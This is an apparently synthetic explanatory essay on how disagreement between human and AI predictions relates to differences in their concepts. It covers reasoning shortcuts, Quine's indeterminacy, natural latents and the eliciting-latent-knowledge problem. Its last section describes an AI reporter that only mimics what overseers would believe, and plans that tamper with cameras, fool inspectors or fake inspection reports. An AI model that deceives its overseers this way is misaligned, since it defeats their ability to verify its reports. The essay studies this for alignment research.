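# Disagreement between human and AI predictions as a sign that their concepts differ

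## What it means for a person and an AI to share a concept

An AI model that sorts or scores things for someone gives its answers in that person's words. It might label a message as abusive or a scan as normal, and an overseer, usually a person but sometimes another system, decides whether the answer is acceptable. This depends on a shared vocabulary, but the model and the overseer can use the same word to draw different distinctions.

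Suppose a delivery company uses a model to flag damaged parcels, and a claims clerk oversees it. The clerk considers a parcel damaged if its contents are broken, but the model, which was trained on photographs of boxes, flags any parcel whose box is dented. Dents and breakages mostly occur together, so the difference rarely shows. If 930 of 1,000 parcels have neither fault, 50 have both, 15 have only a dent and 5 have only broken contents, the clerk and the model agree on 980 of them. A clerk who spot-checks twenty parcels at random then has about a two in three chance of finding no disagreement (0.98^20).

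Here, a concept is a rule for sorting cases. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a set of rules that describe objects. For example, the concept of a haiku is the logic that separates haiku from other poems, and someone who misunderstands it applies a different rule. Nobody can test a rule on every possible case, but school exams need only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. A model may misunderstand things in ways that no student does, and an exam written for students could miss those misunderstandings.

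*Alignment Games* (2026), which proposes structured exchanges for repairing differences between two rules, counts only the differences relevant to the task at hand. The clerk and the model might disagree about parcels with water stains, but if no such parcel ever arrives, the disagreement doesn't affect the task.

### Disagreement and concept mismatch

In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish two things that people conflate in everyday talk about disagreement. Divergence, or disagreement in plain English, is when two parties judge the same claim differently. Misalignment is when they represent the subject of the claim differently. When misalignment concerns what a single word or label means, "concept mismatch" is a more descriptive name.

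Disagreement has a simple measure. Let S be a claim, and let P1(S) and P2(S) be the probabilities that the two parties give it. Their disagreement is the absolute difference:

|P1(S) − P2(S)|

Disagreement about a claim runs from 0, when both parties give it the same probability, to 1, when one is certain it is true and the other is certain it is false. If the clerk gives "this parcel is damaged" a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.9, the disagreement is 0.8. To measure disagreement over many claims at once, we can treat each party's list of probabilities as a point in space and take the straight-line distance between the two points.

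The formula assumes that S is one claim, but with a word like "damaged" it may be two. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses an old example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved. Chalmers tests such cases by barring the disputed word and seeing whether any dispute is left. Without "damaged", the clerk and the model can still say whether the contents are broken and whether the box is dented. If they agree on both, the 0.8 came from a difference in how they use "damaged".

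Sometimes the test can't be run because no other words are available. The two sides may also understand the replacement words differently, in which case they have to repeat the test. Chalmers points out that a dispute over a word can still matter, as it does in contracts. If a refund depends on whether a parcel was "damaged", somebody has to settle what the word covers.

Concept mismatch is hard to measure because we can't directly observe the rule a person uses, and often can't observe a model's either. The usual approach is to ask which things are alike. Suppose a clerk and a model are judging three parcels. Parcel A has a dented box and broken contents, B has a dented box and intact contents, and C has an undented box and broken contents. Both call A damaged, but when asked which parcel is most like A, the clerk picks C and the model picks B. Their different choices reveal the mismatch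 even though they agree about A.

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, can measure how closely people and an AI agree about how concepts relate to each other. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 67 words for common objects. People and language models rated how related the two words were in each of the 2,211 possible pairs. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between each model's ratings and the human ratings, which is 1 when both put the pairs in the same order of relatedness and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. GPT-4o's averaged ratings correlated with the human average at 0.74, and those of the older GPT-3.5 at 0.46. The match was closer for pairs within a category, such as cow and goat, than for pairs across categories, such as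 cow and phone.

Such a score compares only the structure of two sets of judgments. Two people whose private experiences of red differ will still match if both place red nearer to purple than to green. The score can also miss a difference that matters to an overseer. A clerk and a model could arrange all parcels identically on a line from pristine to wrecked, yet start calling them damaged at different points along it. Ratings also depend on which feature the rater compares, since two parcels may weigh the same but be in different condition. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) notes that the number of judgments needed rises with the square of the number of items.

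### The four combinations

Since predictions can be the same or different, and so can concepts, there are four possible situations.

| | Same concept | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | Both mean broken contents, and both flag a crushed box of shattered plates. | The clerk means broken contents, the model means a dented box, and both flag the crushed box of plates. |
| Different predictions | Both mean broken contents, but only the clerk has looked inside. | The clerk passes a dented box with a sound vase in it, and the model flags it. |

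An overseer who takes every disagreement between a person and an AI as a sign that their concepts differ, and every agreement as a sign that they share a concept, will be wrong when the two share a concept but still disagree, or when they agree despite having different concepts.

Oktar and colleagues illustrate the top right corner with early astronomy. Some astronomers put the Earth at the centre of the universe and others put the Sun there. Their models had very different structures but gave closely similar predictions of where the planets would appear in the sky. Anyone who compared the two camps on those predictions, or on the date of the next eclipse, would have concluded that they agreed. Further observations did not necessarily help. Both sides felt confirmed by the fact that the stars look the same size all year. On the Earth-centred view, the stars are always equally far away, while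 on the Sun-centred view they are so distant that the Earth's movement makes no visible difference. The cycles of Venus could separate the models, because the two models predicted them differently. The astronomers disagreed about a whole picture of the heavens rather than one word, but there are also formal proofs that equal predictions can hide different concepts. Training that rewards an AI model for matching human judgments can push it towards the same corner.

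The example for the bottom left corner is compulsory vaccination. Two people may both believe that vaccines come out of scientific research, and so look alike on a measure of what they think about vaccine development, but disagree about the law because only one of them trusts academic research. Conversely, two people with different ideas of which institutions develop vaccines may both support the law because each trusts the institutions they have in mind.

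In the 2023 preprint, Oktar and colleagues concluded that disagreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for mismatch. The published version adds the qualification that a perfect match would guarantee the same verdict if the measure captured everything that bears on the judgment and the parties reasoned in similar ways. In the vaccination example, the two people seemed to share a concept only because the measure left out their trust in research. Even with a complete measure, people can agree while their concepts differ, as the astronomers show. The qualification changes little for an overseer, because no practical measure covers everything, and a clerk and a model can mean exactly the same thing by "damaged" and still disagree because they are looking at different sides of the box.

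*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reported that scaling up image-recognition models made them better at assigning the correct label without consistently bringing them closer to human judgments of similarity. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, cites work in which the better object recognisers often matched people less closely. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) showed that further training aimed at human similarity judgments considerably narrowed the gap between models and people.

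It also takes more evidence to establish a mismatch than a disagreement. One answer from each party is enough to show that they disagree, but Oktar and colleagues argue that inferring a mismatch requires at least a systematic pattern of disagreement over a range of judgments. In their example, a lender is deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar adviser. The lender can learn little from a single odd recommendation. If the adviser's recommendations fall as applicants' credit scores rise, however, the lender can infer that the adviser understands credit scores differently. People may not be good at this kind of inference. The same paper mentions research showing that teachers are fairly accurate about which facts a pupil knows but much less accurate about the pupil's alternative model, such as a circulatory system in which the lungs play no part.

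### Predicting the world and predicting the model

So far, the clerk and the model have been judging the same parcel. If the question is whether its contents are broken, someone can open the box and check both judgments. An overseer can also make a different kind of prediction, about what the model will say.

Researchers who study explanations use the term "simulatability", which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the model's answer to one input, along with its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to an altered version of that input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested in two phases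 whether seeing a model's own explanations improves such predictions.

Even without explanations, people form expectations about a model from watching it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people seeing a language model get a question right or wrong and then judging where else it would succeed. These generalisations followed consistent patterns but were not always sound. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them.

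The two comparisons measure different things, and it is easy to mistake a result from one for a result about the other. A clerk who has worked beside the model for a month may know that it flags every dent, and may predict its verdicts perfectly while disagreeing with many of them. This clerk has learned the model's concept without sharing it. A clerk whose predictions keep failing misunderstands the model, but may be wrong about its skill rather than about the meaning of a word.

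The overseer also can't rely on asking the model what it means. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, warns that a model explaining itself in human language may substitute the nearest human concept for the one it uses. The explanation would then sound right but describe a different rule from the one the model follows. But the overseer can check whether an explanation predicts the model's answers on new cases.

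### What else can cause a disagreement

When the clerk says "fine" and the model says "damaged", at least seven things could be behind it:

- Overseer error: the clerk overlooked a cracked plate.
- Model error: the model applies the clerk's own rule but took a shadow for a crack.
- Different information: the clerk has opened the box, and the model has seen only the outside.
- Random variation: one of them would answer differently on a second try.
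- A vague question: nobody has settled whether a scratched lid counts.
- Different aims: the clerk wants to avoid needless refunds, while the model's training penalised it mainly for missed breakages.
- Different concepts: the clerk means the contents, and the model means the box.

Several of these are familiar from research on data annotation, in which people label examples for a model to learn from. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) drew on 132 publications and ten interviews to identify five sources of problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. They argue that problems which look alike in the finished labels often need different remedies. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined cases in which annotators disagreed about which of a model's answers was better. Some disagreed because the request had more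 than one valid reading, and others because their tastes differed, for instance in how long an answer should be. Annotators can disagree for either reason without anyone having made a mistake.

Random variation is the easiest cause to check, because one can ask the same question twice. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used repetition to separate this noise from differences in meaning. About 1,800 people answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, with each question asked twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random gave the same answer only 50% of the time. If noise alone caused the disagreement, people would match one another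 about as often as they match themselves. Participants also tended to expect about two thirds of others to agree with them, whatever the true figure was. So there may be no single human concept of "finch" or "damaged" to compare with a model's. A fair comparison needs a human baseline, the rate at which people agree with one another on the same items.

A person and a model can disagree because they have different information, even if they share a concept. A model that uses "damaged" to mean "broken contents" but has information only about the outside of the box would also flag dented parcels, because a dent is the best evidence available. Giving the model information about the inside can help separate the two explanations. If it then stops flagging a dented box whose vase is intact, the earlier flag was due to missing information. If it still classifies the parcel as damaged, a different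 concept becomes a much better explanation. Sharing evidence does not always reduce disagreement, however. Oktar and colleagues describe two people who hear the same source argue that humans are changing the climate. One takes the source's word as a sign of truth and the other as a sign of falsehood, so their views move further apart the more they hear.

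## What theory says predictions can reveal about concepts

Suppose a model must determine whether exactly one of two switches is on. It has a detector for each switch and a fixed rule that outputs "yes" when the two readings differ. Both detectors work backwards, reading "on" when the switch is off and "off" when it is on. The model still gets every answer right, because inverting both readings never changes whether they differ.

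An overseer who has tried all four combinations of the two switches and found no error might reuse the detectors to check whether both switches are on.

| Left switch | Right switch | Detector readings | "Exactly one on?" | "Both on?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | on, on | no (right) | yes (wrong) |
| off | on | on, off | yes (right) | no (right) |
| on | off | off, on | yes (right) | no (right) |
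| on | on | off, off | no (right) | no (wrong) |

The new question produces errors on two of the four inputs. The overseer had already tried every input with the old question, so more testing with it could not have exposed the fault.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic AI joins a neural network to explicit logical rules. The network turns raw input, such as a photograph, into concepts, and the rules turn the concepts into an answer. Developers usually train these systems on the answers alone, because labelling every concept is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "reasoning shortcut" when a system gives accurate answers and obeys its rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts.

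Their main example is a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time. But its explanations are false, because it reports a red light when someone is crossing the road. The mistake becomes dangerous if an engineer reuses the detectors in an ambulance and adds a rule allowing it to pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on with people in front of it.

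A shortcut is possible whenever the rule gives the same answer for more than one combination of concepts. In the example of the two switches, each of the four positions has two pairs of readings that lead to the right answer. A network that can assign any pair of readings to any position therefore has 2^4 = 16 ways to get every answer right, only one of which is intended. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this count in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. It counts the possible mappings from true concepts to learned ones that give the correct answer on every training example.

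They also tested how often shortcuts occur, using three switches and asking whether an odd number of them were on. Four of the eight combinations lead to each answer, so a system can map each combination to any of four and still answer correctly. This gives 4^8 = 65,536 mappings that make no errors. The researchers trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on all eight combinations until they had 30 near-perfect models of each kind. Every model had learned a shortcut. When the researchers forced the systems to process each switch separately, none learned one. But separate processing doesn't always prevent shortcuts, because the inverted detectors in the two-switch puzzle already work separately.

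The same experiments included real driving scenes, with 21 concepts per scene. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses. One system scored 71 on its driving decisions but 39 on the concepts behind them. Adding labelled concepts to its training raised the concept score to about 61 and lowered the decision score to 68.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) showed that correct answers alone can't, in general, identify the correct concepts. If the rule gives the same answers with other concepts, even an unlimited number of correct answers isn't enough.

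Most AI models have no fixed rule of this kind, so the proofs don't apply to them directly. The problem may be worse for these models, because when a system learns its rule along with its concepts, errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that the possible shortcuts can then become far more numerous. They are more hopeful about models with very broad training, which probably have to separate elementary concepts such as colour and shape to match huge numbers of images to captions. But they also cite work in which language models, prompted to produce concepts and a program for solving a task, produced poorly grounded concepts and still scored well.

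### Quine's indeterminacy

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a more general version of the problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "gavagai?" The speaker agrees when the translator points at another rabbit and disagrees when the translator points at an owl.

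The same answers would also support translating "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so pointing can't separate the two translations. To ask how many gavagai there are, the translator would first have to translate "how many". Quine argued that English speakers settle such questions with articles and plurals, and that a speaker's behaviour doesn't fix how to translate those either. In principle, one could reshuffle all the sentences of a language without changing anything its speakers are disposed to say. The inverted detectors do this on a small scale, reshuffling the readings without changing any answer to one question.

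Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that the right one is hard to find. An overseer doesn't have to decide whether he was correct. If two interpretations of a model's word predict the same answer to every question anyone could ask, in every situation, choosing the wrong one never leads to a wrong prediction about what the model will say. The practical danger is that two interpretations predict the same answers to every question asked so far but different answers to a later one.

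### Nearly equal predictions

Even if an overseer could ask a great many questions, the two sets of answers would probably be close rather than identical. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that models with nearly the same predictions need not have nearly the same internal representations. Their proof applies to a class of models that includes GPT-style language models and many image classifiers.

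A model in this class turns each input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and has another list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible answer y. For a language model, x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next word or part of a word. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the answer a score, f(x)·g(y), and the scores determine the probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all answers y′

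The theorem measures the difference between two models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one input it is:

D(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(y | x) · log[p(y | x) / p′(y | x)], where the sum runs over all answers y

The researchers average this divergence over inputs, and the average is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities. If one model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037. Because the formula weights each answer by its probability under the first model, answers that are improbable under that model add little. If the first model gives an answer a probability of one in a million and the second gives it one in a billion, the probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand, but that answer adds only 0.000007 to the divergence.

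The divergence between two models is zero when they give the same probabilities for every answer to every input. If their representations also use all M dimensions, then those representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, which means that rotating and stretching one model's representations produces the other's.

The guarantee fails when the divergence is small but not zero. For example, when M = 2, each list of numbers is an arrow on a flat page. In one model, the answers have arrows of equal length pointing in different directions, and each input lies closest in direction to the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. A second model shuffles the directions of the answers and moves each cluster of inputs along with its answer, so that the angle between them stays the same. Both models give the same top answer to every input, but the runners-up differ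 because the answers have new neighbours. With a suitable shuffle, no rotation or stretching turns one arrangement into the other.

At this stage the two models still give noticeably different probabilities. But if we make the answers' arrows longer, nearly all the probability moves to the top answer, and the runners-up become so improbable that they add almost nothing to the divergence. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The inputs didn't move, and a measure of how well a linear transformation could match them stayed at or below 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match.

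This proves that such pairs of models exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they repeatedly trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. In one model's internal representation, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another's they lay between cars and horses. The two models performed almost equally well, but the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, which isn't small. The example therefore shows that models with similar performance can differ internally, but it doesn't show this for models with nearly identical predictions.

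The researchers also defined a stricter distance that does limit how different the representations can be. It compares the rescaled logarithms of the probabilities and measures how much the gap between the models varies across inputs and across answers, so improbable answers matter as much as probable ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The limit is only informative when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for the limit to be informative. In simpler experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other on the stricter distance and had more similar representations.

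People don't belong to this class of models. The two models in the construction also sort every input the same way, so their internal difference is not yet a concept mismatch. Still, the result shows that an overseer loses information by comparing only final labels. Two classifiers may both label an image "truck" while one ranks "ship" second and the other ranks "horse" second. Asking for second choices would reveal this difference, which would matter on a blurred photograph where the top choice is no longer clear.

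### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked the opposite question: when do equal predictions guarantee that one party's concept can be translated into the other's? They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations using their own latent variables, meaning things they infer but do not observe. The observations come in two parts, X1 and X2. The theorem uses three conditions:

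- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2.
- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent variable, X1 holds no further information about X2.
- Redundancy: X1 alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X2 alone.

A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a "natural latent". Suppose that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that each has a latent variable that mediates. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's variable is a natural latent if and only if its value can be worked out from Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob uses.

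Their standard example is a sealed container of gas that has settled to an even temperature. Let X1 be the positions and speeds of the molecules in a small region on the left, and X2 the same for a region on the right. Alice's latent variable is the temperature. She can estimate it very precisely from either region, which gives redundancy. Once she knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing about the details on the right from the details on the left, because the molecules move chaotically. This gives mediation.

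Bob may never have heard of temperature. He might track the average energy of a molecule, or something much more complicated. But his variable has to account for everything the two regions have in common. That includes the temperature, because it can be worked out from either region alone. So Bob's variable must contain the temperature in some form, and Alice's concept can be translated into his.

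Nothing weaker than a natural latent guarantees that Bob's variable determines Alice's. Suppose Alice tracks the temperature together with the speed of one particular molecule on the left. Her variable still mediates. But Bob can use X2, the complete state of the right-hand region, as his latent variable, because X1 adds nothing about X2 for someone who already knows X2. X2 doesn't include the speed of a molecule on the left, so Bob's variable doesn't determine Alice's. Whatever variable Alice chooses, Bob can always use X1 or X2 itself. Her guarantee therefore holds only if she could work out her variable from X1 alone and also from X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

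The clerk and the model at the delivery company are in this position. Let X1 be whether the box is dented and X2 whether the contents are broken. The clerk uses "damaged" for X2 and the model uses it for X1. They could agree perfectly about how often dents and breakages occur together, and each variable mediates in the same trivial way that Bob's did. But the clerk's concept isn't redundant, because knowing whether the box is dented doesn't determine whether the contents are broken. Among the 1,000 parcels described earlier, the uncertainty about whether the contents are broken is 0.31 bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), and knowing whether the box is dented only reduces it to 0.10 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's concept of "damaged" contains the clerk's.

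The theorem allows for small shortfalls. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Either batch nearly always reveals the majority side in the other, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

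Several of the theorem's assumptions may fail for a person and an AI model. The two may not agree on the observables, particularly if the model predicts better than the person. The proofs allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, but the theorem as stated assumes exact agreement on the observables. The person and the model must also divide the world into the same parts, but the person may see a box and its contents while the model receives only pixels. Each one's latent variable must explain everything that connects the two parts, but a model might have learned only some of the connection. A natural latent also does not always exist, and an exact one exists only if X1 and X2 are independent given some quantity that each of them reveals.

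The guarantee also covers only whether a translation exists, not which word goes with which variable. A model could represent both dents and breakages and still attach the label "damaged" to the wrong one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that finding out which words refer to natural latents is still hard, but they are optimistic about how often concepts coincide in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already narrowed down the likely meanings, and researchers have found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks. These findings are a reason to expect many shared concepts, but an overseer still has to find out whether a particular one is shared.

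### The same concept with different information

Predictions can also disagree when the concepts are shared. In the two-switch example, another model might have two working detectors but have its view of the right-hand switch covered. If it treats a covered switch as off, it answers "is exactly one on?" wrongly whenever the right-hand switch is on, which is two of the four positions. If all four positions are equally common, an overseer who can see both switches will disagree with this model half the time, but will never disagree with the model whose detectors work backwards. Ranking the two models by how often they disagree with the overseer would therefore favor the one that doesn't share the overseer's concepts.

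Two parties that share a concept can make different predictions without either making a mistake. Based on the figures for the 1,000 parcels, a model that shares the clerk's concept but sees only the outside of a dented box should give "damaged" a probability of 50/65, or 0.77. A clerk who has found the vase inside intact gives it a probability of 0.

Even a concept that comes close to being a natural latent leaves some disagreement of this kind. Suppose two people each see a different batch of 1,000 tosses of Carol's coin, and they mean the same thing by "the side that comes up more often." If every bias is equally likely beforehand, then by a rough calculation they will name different sides about 1.8% of the time, nearly always when the coin is almost fair. If they combine their tosses, the disagreement disappears.

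Quine's translator faces a similar problem, since a speaker with extra information may agree to a sentence that the scene alone wouldn't support. The translator therefore begins with what Quine called observation sentences, such as "it's raining", on which nearly all speakers of a language give the same verdict in the same circumstances. An overseer can likewise start with cases where the human and the AI can both see everything relevant to the answer. Disagreement in those cases is harder to explain by missing information.

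### Varying the questions and the situations

With the two switches, only a new question could expose the fault, because the overseer had run out of new situations. In other tasks, new situations are enough. Marconato and colleagues' overview describes a system that must read pairs of handwritten digits and give their sum. Suppose it has seen only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could misread 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every misreading. The system must read 5 correctly to get 10. It must then read 4 and 3 correctly to get 9 and 8, and once it reads 3 correctly, it must also read 2 correctly to get 5.

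If no new examples are available, a second question about the original pairs may help, but some questions help more than others. The overview considers asking whether the left-hand digit is larger. This rules out the misreading above, which turns 3 and 2 into 1 and 4, but not a system that reads 3 as 4 and 2 as 1, because the sum is still 5 and the left-hand digit is still larger.

Asking for the product as well as the sum is more effective. But a system that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets every sum and product right, so the overview isn't quite accurate when it states that only the correct reading is left for these two pairs. Also asking which digit is larger would expose the swap and leave only the correct reading, although that question was too weak when paired with the sum alone.

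In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on the sums of a small set of digit pairs, on their products, or on both. Systems trained only on sums scored about 0 out of 100 on reading the digits, though one kind scored over 99 on the sums. Systems trained only on products scored between 38 and 78 on the digits. All three kinds scored at least 98 when trained on both.

So an overseer has to choose questions by considering which mistaken concepts could still produce correct answers. "Are both switches on?" exposes inverted detectors, but it would miss detectors connected to each other's switches. "Is the left-hand switch on?" would catch either fault. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind in a task's rules. It also shows that checking every pair of concepts for a possible swap can miss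 shortcuts, because three or more concepts can trade places in a cycle even when no two of them could swap alone. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

The overseer can also ask about the concepts directly, as with the left-hand switch. But in the worst case this requires checking every combination of concepts, since a flexible enough model can be right on all the combinations someone has checked and wrong on the rest. The overseer can also train several models on the same task and see whether they learn the same concepts, although they may all learn the same wrong ones.

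All of these methods work best when someone can write down the rules and list the alternatives, as with switches and digits. For "damaged", an overseer can think of some alternatives, such as dents or water stains, and look for parcels that separate them. A dented box with an intact vase is more useful here than hundreds of parcels in perfect condition. But nobody can list every rule a large model might have learned, so agreement across varied questions and situations rules out only the mismatches that would have shown up in the cases the overseer tried.

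## When the model has learned to say what the overseer expects

Every method so far relies on the model answering from its own concepts. If the delivery company's model uses "damaged" to mean "dented", its disagreement with the clerk about a dented box with an intact vase will expose the difference. But suppose the company trained the model on the clerk's past verdicts, and the model learned to predict what the clerk would conclude from the same photographs. It would agree with the clerk about that parcel and every other, including those whose photographs mislead the clerk.

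### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this problem with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video would look good to a person.

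Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a false picture, and the predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor has to compute what will happen to the diamond and the camera. The information the overseer needs is therefore somewhere in the predictor's internal calculations.

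To extract it, the developers add a reporter, a component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases where people can't tell.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human concepts. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone.

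| What happens | What the camera shows | Overseer's conclusion: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera is honest | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and the camera is honest | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

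The human simulator by definition gives the overseer's own answer, so the two never disagree, whatever the question or video. The direct translator disagrees with the overseer only when the camera is misleading, which is when the overseer most needs an accurate answer.

This is a concept mismatch without any disagreement. The overseer asks where the diamond is, but the human simulator outputs what somebody watching the video would believe. In practice, a human simulator would be imperfect and would sometimes disagree with the overseer, but those disagreements would come from errors in its model of the overseer and would reveal nothing about the diamond.

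Training can even favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If the people who label the simple cases make a mistake, training rewards the human simulator for reproducing it and penalises the direct translator for giving the true answer.

The overseer could install more cameras or send someone to look inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues think such precautions are sensible but don't want to depend on them. An AI that searches for plans whose results look good may find plans that fool the extra cameras, or that incapacitate the inspector and fake the inspection report.

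The developers could also train the reporter on cases where someone knows more than the people watching. For example, a person could stage thefts designed to fool viewers and then label them truthfully. A reporter that imitates ordinary viewers would get these cases wrong, but it could learn to imitate a more thorough viewer instead. If human thieves could exploit a hundred software faults and a typical viewer thinks of three, this reporter can check all hundred. It would still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could help people stage and label more sophisticated thefts, but the reporter could then imitate people with assistants, and would fail on thefts those people couldn't understand.

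### Ontology mismatch

People might try to close this gap by adopting the predictor's own model of the world, but that model may contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond.

An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. Sometimes translating between two ontologies is easy. A person may think of the diamond as being "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag", while the predictor records what is at each point in space. The direct translator only has to find the points that contain the diamond and check which description fits.

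Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to show how translation can become harder. In this game, the cells of a grid live or die according to a few fixed rules. Their imaginary observers see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid. The observers explain the changing counts with objects such as a "D", which has size five and moves diagonally. The predictor tracks individual cells and has no concept of a D. To report one, a direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up a D, whereas a human simulator only needs the observers' rules for how Ds behave. As the patterns get larger, the description of the translator grows in proportion to the number of cells, while that of the simulator grows more slowly. Training that favours simple solutions could therefore favour the simulator.

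In another possible mismatch, people think in terms of solid objects while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or people think in terms of atoms while the AI thinks in terms of vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues consider such a clean difference in physics unlikely, though it is easy to picture. An AI might instead predict events using higher-level concepts than people do, such as principles of sociology that don't refer to any individual's beliefs or desires.

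They are most worried about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's internal calculations don't correspond to higher-level or lower-level versions of human concepts, or to anything a person would call a concept. As evidence that this is possible, they note that researchers who look inside large language models recognise some of the structures they find but fail to recognise many others. They also think the models might mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't found yet. A messy mismatch would make it hard to tell whether a model is describing what it has inferred or only predicting what a person would say.

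Even where Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation exists, training could still produce a human simulator instead.

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with a clear answer, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Even here, a correct translation may have to work with a mistaken human concept. In one example, people believe that "miasma", or bad air, causes flu, while the AI has a model of viruses. If ten guests fall ill in the usual way after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma was not the cause. They wouldn't reject a method for failing on this example, because the human idea of miasma is too vague to settle every case.

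### Proposals that rely on comparison

An overseer who never disagrees with a human simulator might still expose it by comparing its answers in different cases, or by checking how it behaves with different predictors. Several proposals build such a comparison into the reporter's training, which then minimises:

errors on the labelled cases + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Since both reporters make the same errors on the labelled cases, training will select the one with the smaller penalty. The aim is to find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

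Christiano and colleagues proposed several penalties and found problems with each. In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, invited other people to propose ways of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, and describes counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

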